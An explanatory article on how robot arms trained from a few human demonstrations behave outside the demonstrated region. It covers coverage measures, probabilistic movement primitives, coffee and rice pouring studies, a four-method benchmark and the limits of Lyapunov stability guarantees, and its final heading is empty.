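# Safety of learned robot motions outside the demonstrated region

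## How robots learn motions from demonstrations, and where the demonstrated region ends

Learning from demonstration is a way of programming a robot by showing it a task. A person carries out the task a few times with the robot arm, a computer records the motion, and a learning method fits a rule that lets the arm perform the task by itself. Someone who cannot write robot code can therefore teach an arm to pour coffee. If the arm has to start from or reach towards a position that nobody demonstrated (an untrained position), it may still succeed, but it may also miss the cup or carry hot coffee through the space where a person's hand is resting. An engineer would like to know which will happen before running the arm.

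### Recording a demonstration

*Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues, 2020) groups the ways of recording a task into three. In kinesthetic teaching, a person moves the robot's arm through the task by hand while the robot's sensors log joint angles and torques. In teleoperation, the person steers the arm with a device such as a joystick or virtual-reality headset. In passive observation, the person does the task with their own body while the robot watches, so software must also work out how to translate the human movement to a machine with a different build. Kinesthetic teaching and teleoperation both record motions that the robot itself made, and "demonstration" here means one recorded execution of either kind.

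In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people teach a robot arm to pick up a peg, touch a measuring point with a probe and wrap a cable. Each recording contained the robot's pose, its gripper state and camera images. Demonstrations of the probe task took an average of 19.5 seconds by hand and 39.2 seconds by joystick.

People usually give few demonstrations. To compare learning methods on a real arm, Rana, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmark for Skill Learning from Demonstration*, collected six demonstrations per person for most tasks, one from each of three starting positions with the object in each of two places. Gaps between demonstrated positions are therefore normal.

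### From recordings to a policy

Learning turns the recordings into a policy, which Ravichandar and colleagues define as a function $\pi: X \to Y$ from available information to actions. The information may be the time since the motion began, the state of the robot and its surroundings (joint angles, say, or the position of a cup), or raw observations such as camera images. In the simplest version, fitting means finding the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

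$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \pi_\theta(x_i) - y_i \rVert^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the information at recorded instant $i$ and $y_i$ is what the demonstrator had the robot do at that instant. The sum runs over recorded instants only. The policy's output at some $x$ far from every $x_i$ does not enter it at all, so two policies can match the demonstrations equally well and still move the arm quite differently from a new start. Producing a motion for a state or task parameter outside the demonstrated region is extrapolation, and according to *Learning and Extrapolation of Robotic Skills using Task-Parameterized Equation Learner Networks* (2022), imitation methods generalise well within the range of their training data but tend to produce unpredictable motions beyond it.

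Policies differ in how much of the motion they determine at once. A movement primitive is a compact learned model of a single motion, such as reaching for a cup. *Movement Primitives in Robotics* (Gutierrez, Cloud and Beksi, 2026) describes the best-known kind, the dynamic movement primitive, as a damped spring that pulls the arm towards a goal, plus a learned push that recreates the shape of the demonstrated motion. One demonstration is enough to fit it. With a new start or goal, the same equations produce a new path, and a computer can calculate the whole path and its timing before the arm moves. A person or a program can inspect this planned trajectory.

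There is much less to inspect in a camera-driven policy. In *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to restock a supermarket shelf with chips. A large neural network takes in camera images and a written instruction, and outputs a short sequence of actions called a chunk. The robot carries out the chunk, takes new images, and computes the next one, so its path beyond the current chunk depends on images the camera has not yet taken. The new images let the robot correct itself, but small errors can also carry it into unfamiliar scenes where it makes larger ones, a problem called compounding error.

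### Three measures of the demonstrated region

The demonstrated region is the part of the space of states and task parameters that the demonstrations cover. A task parameter is any quantity that varies between executions, such as the position of a cup or the starting position of the arm. The region matters because performance tends to depend on it. *DemoGen* (2025) trained a policy on demonstrations spread over the workspace in four different ways and tested it at 441 object placements. The range of placements where the policy worked was closely tied to where the objects had been in the demonstrations. Defining the region also requires choosing a measure of coverage.

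The convex hull is the easiest to picture. For positions on a table, it is the area inside a string pulled tight around all the demonstrated positions. A point $x$ belongs to it if $x = \sum_i w_i x_i$ for some weights $w_i \ge 0$ that add up to 1. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), a test of four policies on a low-cost arm, reports how many of a ball's 25 starting positions in testing lay outside the area spanned by the training positions. With 12 demonstrations, 9 lay outside. With 50 demonstrations 5 did, and with 200 it was still 5, all at the edges of the camera's view. Between 50 and 200 demonstrations, however, the median distance from a test position to the nearest demonstrated one fell from 12 mm to 5 mm. The hull does not reflect this change because it shows only the outer boundary of the demonstrations, not how densely they fill it.

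Checking whether a new point lies inside the convex hull of the training data also breaks down for camera images, which consist of thousands of numbers. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in any dataset with more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull, so every new image would count as extrapolation. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that most test points do fall inside the hull when it is computed from the activity of a network's last hidden layer, and that closeness to the training data tracks accuracy better than hull membership does. The hull is a reasonable first check for a cup's position, but some measure of closeness seems better for images.

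A confidence region is centered on the mean of the demonstrations rather than drawn from their outer edge. Rana and colleagues tested one starting point inside a 90% confidence interval around the mean of the demonstrated starting points, and three outside it. In two dimensions, the natural reading of this interval is an ellipse containing 90% of a normal distribution fitted to the demonstrated starting points.

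Mahalanobis distance puts a number on how far out a point lies:

$$d_M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the demonstrated points and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which describes how widely they spread in each direction and how the directions vary together. In one dimension, $d_M$ is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the demonstrated cup positions vary independently, with standard deviations of 20 cm left to right and 2 cm front to back, a cup 6 cm to the right of the mean has $d_M = 0.3$ and a cup 6 cm in front of the mean has $d_M = 3$. For a normal distribution in the plane, the ellipse that contains a fraction $p$ of the probability is the curve where $d_M = \sqrt{-2\ln(1-p)}$, or about 2.15 for 90%. The confidence region is therefore a cut-off on Mahalanobis distance, at least when both use the same fitted distribution.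 Errors in the fit affect both, and six demonstrations give only a rough estimate of $\Sigma$. If all six positions lie on a straight line, $\Sigma$ has no inverse and the formula can't be used without modification.

### Where the measures disagree

Suppose a teacher guides an arm to wipe two round patches of a table, each 10 cm in radius, that lie side by side with their centres 80 cm apart. A vase stands midway between them. If the recorded gripper positions fill each patch evenly, their standard deviation within each patch is 5 cm in each direction. For both patches combined, the left-to-right standard deviation is $\sqrt{40^2+5^2} \approx 40.3$ cm.

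| Gripper position | In the convex hull? | $d_M$, one distribution for all points | $d_M$ to the nearer patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the left patch | yes | 0.99 | 0 |
| Midway, at the vase | yes | 0 | 8.0 |
| 12 cm outward from the left centre | no | 1.29 | 2.4 |

The middle row is worrying because the vase lies inside the hull, although nobody ever showed the arm there. It also lies at the exact mean of the single distribution fitted to all the demonstrations, so it gets a better score than the centre of a patch that the teacher wiped. Only the distance to the nearer patch marks it as unfamiliar, and it does so by a wide margin. The measures also differ in the bottom row, where the point 2 cm past the edge of the demonstrations is outside the hull but well inside the 90% ellipse of the single distribution.

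Sala Sisó and colleagues use the nearest-cluster version. They fit a mixture of several normal distributions and score each new state by its squared distance to the closest one, which gives the same ranking as the distance itself. They worry about the opposite error, that a single cluster would flag legitimate alternative ways of doing the task as anomalies.

They also measure distance in the network's internal encoding of the robot's state, reasoning that training shapes this encoding around what matters for control. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) applies the same idea to a policy's encoding of 3D camera data, where the distance was more stable than several nearest-neighbour scores. The distance measures only unfamiliarity. In a rice-scooping test in *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025), the distance for the weakest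 policy peaked at about 160 when the spoon strayed outside the target bowl and the robot got stuck. However, two stronger policies with similar distances differed in how well they did the task.

### Task failure and hazard

A task failure is a motion that does not reach the goal. A hazard is a motion that can cause harm, for example through a spill, a collision, or excessive speed or force. A motion can be either, both or neither. If an arm delivers a cup and touches nothing on the way, the motion is neither. If the arm brushes a person's hand but still delivers the cup, the motion is a hazard but not a failure. If it stops 10 cm short and holds still, the task fails but nobody is hurt. If it tips the coffee into someone's lap, the motion is both a failure and a hazard.

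A success rate does not distinguish unsafe motions from harmless failures. Vanc and colleagues replayed each of their 168 demonstrations at least three times, except for about 4% that they ran only once because they judged that the motion could damage the task board or the robot. They recorded those as unsuccessful, so a replay that might have broken the robot counts the same as a peg that missed the bowl. All the replays repeated recorded motions under the conditions of the recording, so a motion can be unsafe even inside the demonstrated region, however that region is measured.

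Rana and colleagues came closer to separating the two. Five online raters watched each video of the robot and rated their agreement that it had "efficiently and safely completed the goal(s) of the task". This rating combined completion, efficiency and safety, but raters who did not strongly agree could then select "incomplete", "inefficient" and "unsafe" separately. They judged "unsafe" by impression, without a threshold of force or distance.

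### Unsafe plans and unsafe executions

An unsafe planned trajectory would cause harm if the robot followed it. An unsafe execution is a rollout (one run of the policy from start to finish) in which the robot makes a dangerous motion. Either can occur without the other. An unsafe plan hurts nobody if an engineer checks it and refuses to run it. A safe plan can lead to an unsafe execution if a cup slips, the table is 3 cm higher than in the robot's model, or someone reaches across the robot's path.

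Actual collisions and planned collisions need separate counts. A laboratory that stops every bad plan by hand could truthfully report no collisions for a policy that proposes one every tenth time, and a buyer who reads only the collision count would learn nothing about how the policy behaves when nobody intervenes. If the policy plans in chunks, a check on the plan covers only the current chunk, and a harmless chunk can leave the arm in a position from which the next one does damage.

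### What successful demonstrations leave out

Recorded demonstrations mostly do not show a robot what to avoid, partly by design. Sala Sisó and colleagues advise teachers to record only efficient, successful behaviour and to cut an episode where failure becomes evident, although they keep the recoveries that follow a mistake. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) notes that training data in imitation learning naturally consists of successes. Such data shows paths that were acceptable, but not how much further the arm could have gone before something broke.

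*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) uses a toy example to show how much safe demonstrations leave undetermined. On a 5 by 5 grid where some cells are forbidden, there are $2^{25}$ (about 33.6 million) possible forbidden regions. One safe path cuts that to 262,144. Four safe paths cut it to 256, or $2^8$, because they cross 17 cells between them and each of the other eight could be free or forbidden. More safe paths through the same 17 cells would not reduce the number further. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) states the general difficulty that if two constraints differ only in states the expert never visits, it is unclear how to choose between them. A robot that treats everything untried as forbidden can do little that is new, but if it treats everything untried as permitted, it will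 eventually do something forbidden.

If we assume that the demonstrator always took the most efficient permitted path, then any more efficient path must have crossed something forbidden. In the grid example, this assumption reduces the 256 possibilities to 3. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) and *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) build on assumptions of this kind. But people guiding an arm by hand often take a wider path than necessary out of caution or habit, which can make free space look forbidden. Barekatain, Habibi and Voos (2024) say in *A Practical Roadmap to Learning from Demonstration for Robotic Manipulators in Manufacturing* that when robots share a workspace with people, the teacher has to teach safety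 strategies as well as the task.

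## A coffee-pouring arm trained on one demonstration and on two

Gomez-Gonzalez, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptation and Robust Learning of Probabilistic Movement Primitives*, measured how well a learned pouring motion works at positions that nobody demonstrated. A person guided a seven-jointed arm by hand as it tipped a spoonful of coffee into the brewing chamber of a coffee maker. For the test, the researchers switched from ground coffee to whole beans, which let them define success simply as every bean landing in the chamber.

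The researchers marked 20 positions for the coffee maker on an A2 sheet of paper (42 by 59.4 cm). Ten training positions, T1 to T10, covered the sheet evenly. Ten validation positions, V1 to V10, also covered the sheet but lay as far as possible from the training positions. Cameras located the coffee maker, and software adapted the learned motion to its position.

After one demonstration, at T1, the arm poured cleanly at T1 and at V5, the nearest validation position, 10.4 cm away. It spilled at the other nine validation positions and at T2 through T10. After a second demonstration, at T2, it poured cleanly at all 18 remaining positions.

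The coverage measures described earlier work poorly here. The convex hull of two positions is the line segment between them, so a check based on the hull would have rejected nearly all of those 18 clean pours. Mahalanobis distance can't be computed, because the covariance matrix of two points in a plane has no inverse.

These results do not establish that two demonstrations are enough for pouring. The researchers always added positions in the same order, so they tested only one pair. They warn that if the pair had been T1 and T8, pouring elsewhere on the sheet would probably fail and the planned movement "might be dangerous to execute", but they did not train on that pair. They also report no planned movement in the coffee test that they refused to run. Even if the 18 positions were a random sample, success at all of them would be compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 15%, at 95%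 confidence. The scoring also treats one stray bean on the table as the same failure as a whole spoonful.

### How a probabilistic movement primitive works

The arm used a probabilistic movement primitive, or ProMP, which stores a range of motions instead of a single path. Fitting one starts by rescaling time, so that every demonstration runs from $z=0$ to $z=1$ however long it took. The angle of joint $d$ is then a weighted sum of $K$ fixed curves, called basis functions:

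$$y_d(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \omega_{d,k}\,\phi_k(z) + \text{noise}.$$

Each joint of the coffee arm had five basis functions: three smooth bumps at different times, a constant and a straight line. With seven joints, a list $\omega$ of 35 weights replaces the several hundred angle readings per joint in one demonstration.

Different demonstrations give different weights. A ProMP describes the weights with a normal (Gaussian) distribution, $\omega \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)$. The mean $\mu$ gives the average motion, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the weights vary around the mean. For 35 weights, $\Sigma$ has 630 distinct entries, of which 105 relate weights of the same joint and 525 describe how different joints vary together.

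The obvious estimate of the covariance from $N$ demonstrations is

$$\Sigma^* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (\omega_n-\mu)(\omega_n-\mu)^{\top}.$$

With one demonstration, $\mu$ equals $\omega_1$ and the matrix is zero. A single recording gives one elbow angle and one wrist angle at each instant. We can't tell from that pair whether the wrist should turn when the elbow bends, or how far either joint may move on its own. This matters because an arm with seven joints can bring a spoon to the same point in many ways, and only some of them keep the spoon level.

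To adapt the motion, the software conditions the distribution on a target. It keeps the motions that pass through the required joint angles $y^*$ at a chosen instant, weighted by how likely they were to begin with. The new mean is

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + G\,(y^* - \Phi\mu), \qquad G = \Sigma\Phi^{\top}(\Phi\Sigma\Phi^{\top}+\Sigma_y)^{-1},$$

where $\Phi$ turns weights into joint angles at that instant and $\Sigma_y$ is the covariance of the sensor noise. *Phase Distribution in Probabilistic Movement Primitives* (2022) gives the same rule without the noise term. The position of a coffee maker is not a joint angle, so Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues first search for joint angles that reach it while staying close to the demonstrated ones.

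The matrix $G$ depends on the demonstrations and the chosen instant but not on the target $y^*$, so the correction grows in proportion to the target's distance from the mean, without limit. The new covariance, $\Sigma - G\Phi\Sigma$, does not depend on $y^*$ either. The spread around the planned motion is therefore the same whether the target is close to the demonstrations or far from them, so a narrow spread is not evidence that the motion is safe.

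The 18 clean pours suggest that ProMPs can sometimes adapt to points outside the demonstration set. The survey *Learning Skills from Demonstrations* (2022) concludes that they cannot, which seems too strong. The formula produces a motion for any target, but it doesn't indicate whether that motion is good.

### What the prior adds

Two demonstrations are still far too few to estimate 630 numbers. The plain estimate $\Sigma^*$ has no inverse until there are more demonstrations than weights, so at least 36 here. Gutierrez and colleagues also warn that estimates can be unstable when demonstrations are scarce. Small changes in a recording can then cause large changes in the planned motion, and Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues consider such a model dangerous to use directly on a robot.

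Their remedy is a prior, an assumption about $\Sigma$ that counts heavily at first and fades as data arrives. It gives the estimate

$$\Sigma = \frac{N_0\,\mathrm{blockdiag}(\Sigma^*) + N\,\Sigma^*}{N_0+N}.$$

"Blockdiag" keeps the entries that relate weights of the same joint and sets the others to zero. Same-joint entries therefore stay unchanged in the estimate, while entries between joints are multiplied by $N/(N_0+N)$. In numerical tests, the estimate became stable at around six demonstrations with the prior and around 50 without it.

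The paper's settings make $N_0 = 72$ for the coffee arm, so after two demonstrations the model keeps only 2/74, or about 3%, of the estimated covariance between joints. Learned coordination between joints therefore probably contributed little to the increase from 1 to 18 clean pours at untrained positions. More likely, the second demonstration helped by showing how far the teacher moved each joint, and how the start, middle and end of each joint's motion varied together.

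Coordination between joints seems to matter more in faster tasks. The same team trained the arm to play table tennis from eight demonstrations, and with that many the model keeps 10% of the covariance between joints. The arm returned 66.3% of balls, compared with 47.7% when the model treated the joints as independent.

### Where a learned tilt starts to spill

A harmless habit in the demonstrations can become a hazard. As a simplified example, suppose a teacher guides an arm carrying a full cup to two places on a table, at 0 cm and 10 cm along its edge. The cup arrives upright at the first and tilted 4° at the second, perhaps because the teacher's wrist turned a little.

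The mean position is 5 cm and the mean tilt is 2°. The variance is 25 for position and 4 for tilt, and their covariance is 10. Conditioning on a new position $p$, with no sensor noise and no prior, gives

$$\text{tilt}(p) = 2 + \frac{10}{25}(p-5) = 0.4\,p.$$

At 40 cm the planned tilt is 16°, four times larger than any the teacher showed. The tilt's conditional variance is still $4 - 10^2/25 = 0$, so the model's output shows no uncertainty. The distance from the mean position, seven standard deviations, would serve as a warning, but someone has to calculate it separately.

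Whether 16° is too much depends on the cup. Still liquid keeps a level surface. If a cylindrical cup of radius $R$ tilts by an angle $\theta$, the liquid climbs by $R\tan\theta$ on the low side and drops by the same amount on the high side. It spills once it climbs past the rim. If the surface starts a height $h$ below the rim, the limit is

$$\theta_{\max} = \arctan\!\left(\frac{h}{R}\right).$$

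*Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots* (Hynninen and Kyrki, 2026) uses the same relation to set a container's slosh limit. For a cup of radius 4 cm filled to 1 cm below the rim, the limit is $\arctan(1/4)$, or about 14°. The planned tilt reaches this limit at 35 cm. At 40 cm the liquid needs 1.15 cm of room but has only 1 cm, so about 7 ml spills. At 60 cm the tilt is 24° and about 39 ml spills. The cup arrives exactly on target in both cases, so a test that checks only the final position would record two successes.

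The prior would reduce this effect. If position and tilt were two joints with one weight each, $N_0$ would be 6 and the covariance between them would shrink to a quarter of its value. The planned tilt at 40 cm would then be 5.5°, well short of a spill. But at 10 cm, the plan would tilt the cup by 2.5° instead of the demonstrated 4°. The smaller tilt would be an improvement if the demonstrated tilt was accidental, but an error if the task needed it.

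All of this assumes still liquid. A steady sideways acceleration of 1 m/s² leans the surface by $\arctan(1/9.81)$, or 5.8°, even in an upright cup. If the lean adds to the tilt, the coffee spills at a tilt of only about 8°, which the plan reaches just past 20 cm. Sudden motions are worse because the liquid overshoots. Hynninen and Kyrki filmed water in a container of the same 4 cm radius while a robot arm made emergency stops. When the stopping motion did not account for the liquid, the surface leaned by 8.3° to 26.4° relative to the container. The upper end of that range would spill coffee from the example cup even if the cup were upright. When the plan included a model of the liquid and a 5° limit on the lean, the lean stayed between 5.0° and 6.2°.

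### One demonstration of latte art

A single demonstration is more useful with the spring-based dynamic movement primitive. In *One-Shot Learning for Double-Shot Latte Art*, Khan, Hernandez Moreno and Le (2026) recorded one barista pouring a heart into a cup of espresso, then tried to reproduce the pour with a robot arm.

Their first version fitted one primitive to the whole pour. It handled badly the 0.7 seconds in which the jug shifts from mixing the milk to drawing the heart. The jug tilted to 59.3° where the barista had reached 46.0°, and its height was off by about 6 cm. The drawing phase then began from the wrong place and put the jug outside the cup. The team judged the motion unsafe and never ran it with milk, so a count of spills would not include this failure.

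The motion was unsafe even with the cup in its demonstrated position, because one set of basis functions, spread evenly over the whole pour, was too coarse for a short, fast movement. When the team split the pour into five phases with a primitive for each, the arm drew a recognisable heart. It also drew one in a larger cup after they shifted the goal by 7 mm. This is encouraging for a single demonstration, but 7 mm is tiny compared with the distances on the coffee arm's sheet, and the team found the shift by trial and error.

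### 150 demonstrations and a bag of rice

More data does not guarantee a clean pour. For their master's thesis at Lund University, *Diffusion Policy for Force- and Vision-Guided Robotic Liquid Pouring Task*, Xie and Zhang (2026) collected 150 demonstrations on a two-armed robot. One arm picks up an empty container, and the other picks up a full one and pours. They poured rice instead of liquid to protect the equipment. They then trained three versions of a diffusion policy, a neural network that starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a sequence of actions, and ran each version 20 times.

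| Inputs besides joint positions | Grasped empty container | Grasped full container | Started pouring | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One camera | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Three cameras | 18 | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Three cameras and joint torques | 19 | 19 | 19 | 9 |

Torque readings from the joints change with the weight in the gripper, so they can help a policy distinguish a full container from an empty one. The version with torques had the most successes, although 9 against 7 is a small difference in 20 trials. It also had the most failures after pouring had begun, with 10 compared with 4 for three cameras alone. With cameras alone, the robot often stopped before pouring, which leaves the rice in the container. The policy with torques started pouring more often, so it had more opportunities to spill. Xie and Zhang don't report how many of the failed pours spilled rice rather than being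 merely incomplete, so the table doesn't show which policy was safer.

They trace the torque version's typical failure to the two containers knocking together. The impact produced torque readings unlike any in the demonstrations, and the arms then moved unexpectedly. These readings put the robot outside the demonstrated region even though no one had chosen a distant position for a container.

A study with a large dataset can also leave extrapolation untested. *FlowVLA* (2026) uses 758 demonstrations of pouring 100, 200 and 300 g of real water to train a robot, then tests it on the unseen amounts of 150 and 250 g. Both lie between amounts in the training data.

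### Does practice have to spill?

A robot that pours badly outside the demonstrated region could practise there. In *ACNMP*, Akbulut, Oztop and colleagues (2020) taught an arm to pour a requested weight of marbles from one cup into another. They gave it 16 demonstrations with starting weights between 650 and 1,200 g, then asked it to pour 1,322 g from a cup weighing 1,400 g. The policy learned from demonstrations alone missed by about 600 g.

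The arm then practised using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy towards actions that earn a better score. Between adjustments, the method kept training the policy on the original demonstrations so that the motion would keep its shape. After 18 practice runs, the error was 27 g.

The error fluctuated widely before reaching 27 g. The first run missed by 591 g and the sixth by 604 g. The eighth missed by only 42 g, but the ninth missed by 417 g. The average error over all 18 runs was 294 g, so anyone standing nearby during practice would have seen much worse pouring than the final figure suggests.

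Those errors were not necessarily spills. The arm started with 1,400 g of marbles and was meant to pour 1,322 g, so it could pour at most 78 g too much. The error was larger than that in 16 of the 18 runs, so in those runs too few marbles must have reached the second cup. The error in grams doesn't distinguish marbles that stayed in the first cup, which is harmless, from marbles that fell outside the second, which would be a hazard with hot coffee.

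Other robots pour too much instead. In *Generalizing Learned Manipulation Skills in Practice*, Wilches, Huang and Sun trained a robot to pour water from ordinary cups and bottles, then gave it a wine bottle with a very different shape. Its average error with the wine bottle was 51 ml, compared with about 5 ml for a familiar cup, and most of the early pours delivered too much. The extra water spills only if the receiving container overflows.

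In their method, the robot learns from its bad pours. If it aims for 100 ml and pours 150 ml, the software relabels the attempt as a correct example of pouring 150 ml and trains on it. After 36 practice pours, the average error with the wine bottle fell to 16 ml. Wilches and colleagues still call practice in one large batch "risky and costly", because the robot makes every pour with the unimproved policy. When they retrained after every ten pours instead, the average error fell from 80 ml to 39, then 30, then 18, and only the first ten practice pours used the unimproved policy.

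Practice on the real task has to include wrong pours, since the policy improves by comparing the result with the target, but those pours need not be dangerous. A team can put a large basin under the cup, use cold water, begin with small rotations that leave some liquid unpoured, or rehearse with simulated fluid. Even so, a score based only on the amount poured does not prevent unsafe changes to the rest of the motion. In a simulated obstacle-avoidance task, Akbulut and colleagues moved the required point further and further from the demonstrations. The method still searched for paths through the point, but their shapes changed significantly, and in that task the shape keeps the path clear of the obstacles.

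Practicing with beans, marbles or rice is safer than practicing with coffee, but it can hide the risk of a spill. Xie and Zhang note that rice does not slosh and lacks the viscosity and surface tension of a liquid. Dry grains can also rest on a slope, which coffee cannot. A cup of rice tilted by 16° on its way across the table would probably arrive full, so the motion would pass the test even though it would spill a cup of coffee.

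## Four learning methods on a real arm started from new positions

Rana and colleagues compared four methods on four tasks with a Sawyer robot arm, whereas the coffee study tested one method on one task. Three quarters of the Sawyer tests started outside the demonstrated region. Nine people taught the tasks by guiding the arm by hand. Three had never worked with a robot, three were familiar with robots but had never taught one this way, and three had done so before.

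The tasks were to touch a small circle on a block (reaching), push the lid of a box closed (pushing), press down two pegs in order (pressing) and draw an S on a whiteboard (writing). The researchers prepared the pressing data in two versions, one whole and one cut into a segment for each peg, so each teacher supplied five datasets. Training four methods on all 45 datasets gave 180 models, and running each model from four starts gave 720 executions. Each video received five ratings, for a total of about 3,600. Even so, each method ran each task from each start only nine times, once per teacher.

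Of the four starts, S1 to S4, only S1 lay inside the 90% confidence region. S2 was farther from the target than S1, and S3 was farther still. S4 was the closest to the target but lay outside the region, so distance to the target is not the same as how unfamiliar a start was.

The probabilistic movement primitive that poured the coffee and a task-parameterised mixture both plan a motion as a function of time. The mixture tracks the average demonstration most closely where the demonstrations agree. The generalized cylinder method fits a tube around the demonstrations. If a new start lies halfway between the tube's centre line and its wall, the arm stays halfway between them along the whole tube. A stable dynamical system assigns a velocity to every position, independent of time, and the motion is mathematically guaranteed to end at the goal.

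### What the arm did in each task

Reaching produced the clearest hazard, although it looks like the easiest task because only the end point matters. From S2 and S3, the stable dynamical system often took long, unpredictable paths and drove the arm into the table. Raters marked these runs incomplete and unsafe. The cylinder method often stopped a short distance from the circle, which was a less harmful fault.

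In pushing, all four methods scored well on average, but from S3 and S4 the mixture sometimes pushed the lid past the closed position into the box and dislodged the box. In pressing, the mixture made unnecessary movements from the same two starts and often pressed neither peg. A few times it made a pressing motion in the air above them, which failed the task but was not hazardous because pressing air damages nothing.

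Only the cylinder method drew a recognisable S from all the starting positions. The dynamical system often drew a long L from S3, which raters marked incomplete, although the motion was mostly smooth and safe. The movement primitive drew uneven curves from S2 and S3 and illegible shapes from S4.

Starting at S4, close to the target, was no easier for the two time-based methods. They often moved the arm back a short way before starting to draw, probably because their plans begin where the demonstrations began. The dynamical system and the cylinder method performed acceptably from S4 on all tasks.

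Ratings generally fell as the starting position moved away from the target, and Rana and colleagues conclude that no method handled distant starts consistently at a level users would accept. The cylinder method came closest. Changing the starting position affected it least in pushing, pressing and writing, but it was the worst of the four at reaching. Better tuning might have helped, because the team used one set of parameters per method for all tasks, reasoning that a novice could not retune a method for every new task.

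Cutting the pressing data into segments made a large difference to the dynamical system and a smaller one to the movement primitive. When the arm presses a peg and withdraws, it passes through the same points going down and coming up. The dynamical system assigns one velocity to each position, so it needs a separate rule for each part of the task.

Models trained by experienced teachers scored better than models trained by novices, by a similar amount for every method. Raters marked the novices' models inefficient more often, but the team reports no such difference for the unsafe label. With three teachers at each level of experience, these results are weak evidence that experienced teachers produce safer motions.

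### How much the ratings reveal about safety

The raters judged the runs only from video, and their main rating combined safety with efficiency and completion. The scoring could also hide a safety concern raised by a minority of raters. The team converted the five answers for each video to a scale from 0 to 3 and counted a median of 2 or more as acceptable. If three raters answered "agree" and two noticed a near miss and answered "strongly disagree", the median would still be 2 and the run would count as acceptable.

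The separate unsafe label avoids some of this. However, the team says table collisions were frequent in reaching but gives no count, so the benchmark is good evidence that such collisions happen, but not of how often. It is also much more informative about new starting positions than about new objects, because the four test conditions varied where the arm started.

### Reproducing the demonstrations is a poor test

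A cheaper test would be to measure how well a model reproduces its own demonstrations. The usual score is the mean squared error

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\lVert x_{t,n}-y_{t,n}\rVert^2,$$

where $x_{t,n}$ is the arm's position at instant $t$ of demonstration $n$, $y_{t,n}$ is the model's position after adjusting for differences in speed, and $T$ is the length of the demonstration. Rana and colleagues ranked the four methods by this error and again by the ratings they earned from new starts. The rankings often disagreed. In writing, all four methods had low errors, but only one of them usually drew an S. In pushing, the error separated methods that the raters considered about equally good, because it counts the whole approach to the box and the raters cared mainly about the lid.

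Part of the problem is that this score, like the fitting error that training minimises, covers only demonstrated motions. Error on demonstrations held back from training can still be a poor guide to success on the robot. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* compared this held-out error with the results of 930 runs of camera-driven policies. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. In 96% of its runs the arm never left its rest position, a failure that held-out demonstrations can't reveal because the demonstrator always moved. When the researcher cut the idle opening seconds from the training recordings, success rose from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70, while the held-out error got slightly worse.

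Some of that mismatch is an artefact of how far ahead each policy predicts. Errors grow with the length of the prediction window, and the policy with the lowest error had the shortest window. But two other policies with equal windows had nearly equal errors after 200 demonstrations, 4.98 and 5.11, yet succeeded in 38% and 73% of their runs. Almost all of the difference in success rates came from how often the arm started moving.

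Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, make held-out error a better predictor of success by scoring only the moments that decide the outcome, such as a grasp or an insertion. They also smooth the predicted actions as the robot would and allow for small differences in timing. Across 27 policies in simulation, the rank correlation between error and success improved from −0.61 to −0.87, where −1 is perfect. With objects placed outside the training area, it improved from −0.77 to −0.88, but that test used held-out demonstrations recorded under the same shifted conditions, so someone has to demonstrate the task at the new positions first.

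The improvement in predicting success may also leave more hazards out of the score. Huang and colleagues exclude most of the free movement between grasps because many different paths there lead to success, but that is when an arm is likely to hit a table.

### What a Lyapunov function proves

The table collisions in reaching are surprising at first, because the stable dynamical system was the method with a guarantee. It learns a rule

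$$\dot{x} = f(x),$$

where $x$ is the position of the robot's hand and $\dot{x}$ is its velocity. If someone bumps the arm, the rule simply supplies the velocity for the new position, and the motion continues from there.

To prove that such a motion reaches its goal $x^*$, engineers look for a Lyapunov function $V$. It assigns a number to every position and must satisfy

$$V(x^*)=0, \qquad V(x)>0 \ \text{ and } \ \nabla V(x)^{\top} f(x)<0 \ \text{ for all other } x.$$

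The last condition means that $V$ falls throughout the motion. We can picture $V$ as height in a bowl with the goal at the bottom. A marble that always moves downhill ends up at the bottom, whatever route it takes. If the conditions hold everywhere and $V$ grows without limit far from the goal, the motion converges to the goal from every start.

The dynamical system in the benchmark comes from *Learning Control Lyapunov Function to Ensure Stability* (Khansari-Zadeh and Billard, 2014). The method first finds a function $V$ that fits the demonstrations. It then fits the demonstrated velocities by regression, without requiring the result to be stable. While the arm moves, the software corrects the regression's velocity where necessary to make $V$ fall. The motion therefore converges whichever standard regression technique the user chooses.

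The correction only ensures that $V$ decreases along the path, so it can allow a path that runs into a table. Far from the demonstrations, both the regression and the shape of $V$ are extrapolations. Rana and colleagues write that methods of this kind guarantee reaching the target but cannot ensure safety or efficiency. Even that guarantee applies only to the equation, because a real arm that hits a table stops there.

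### Getting closer to the goal and hitting the table

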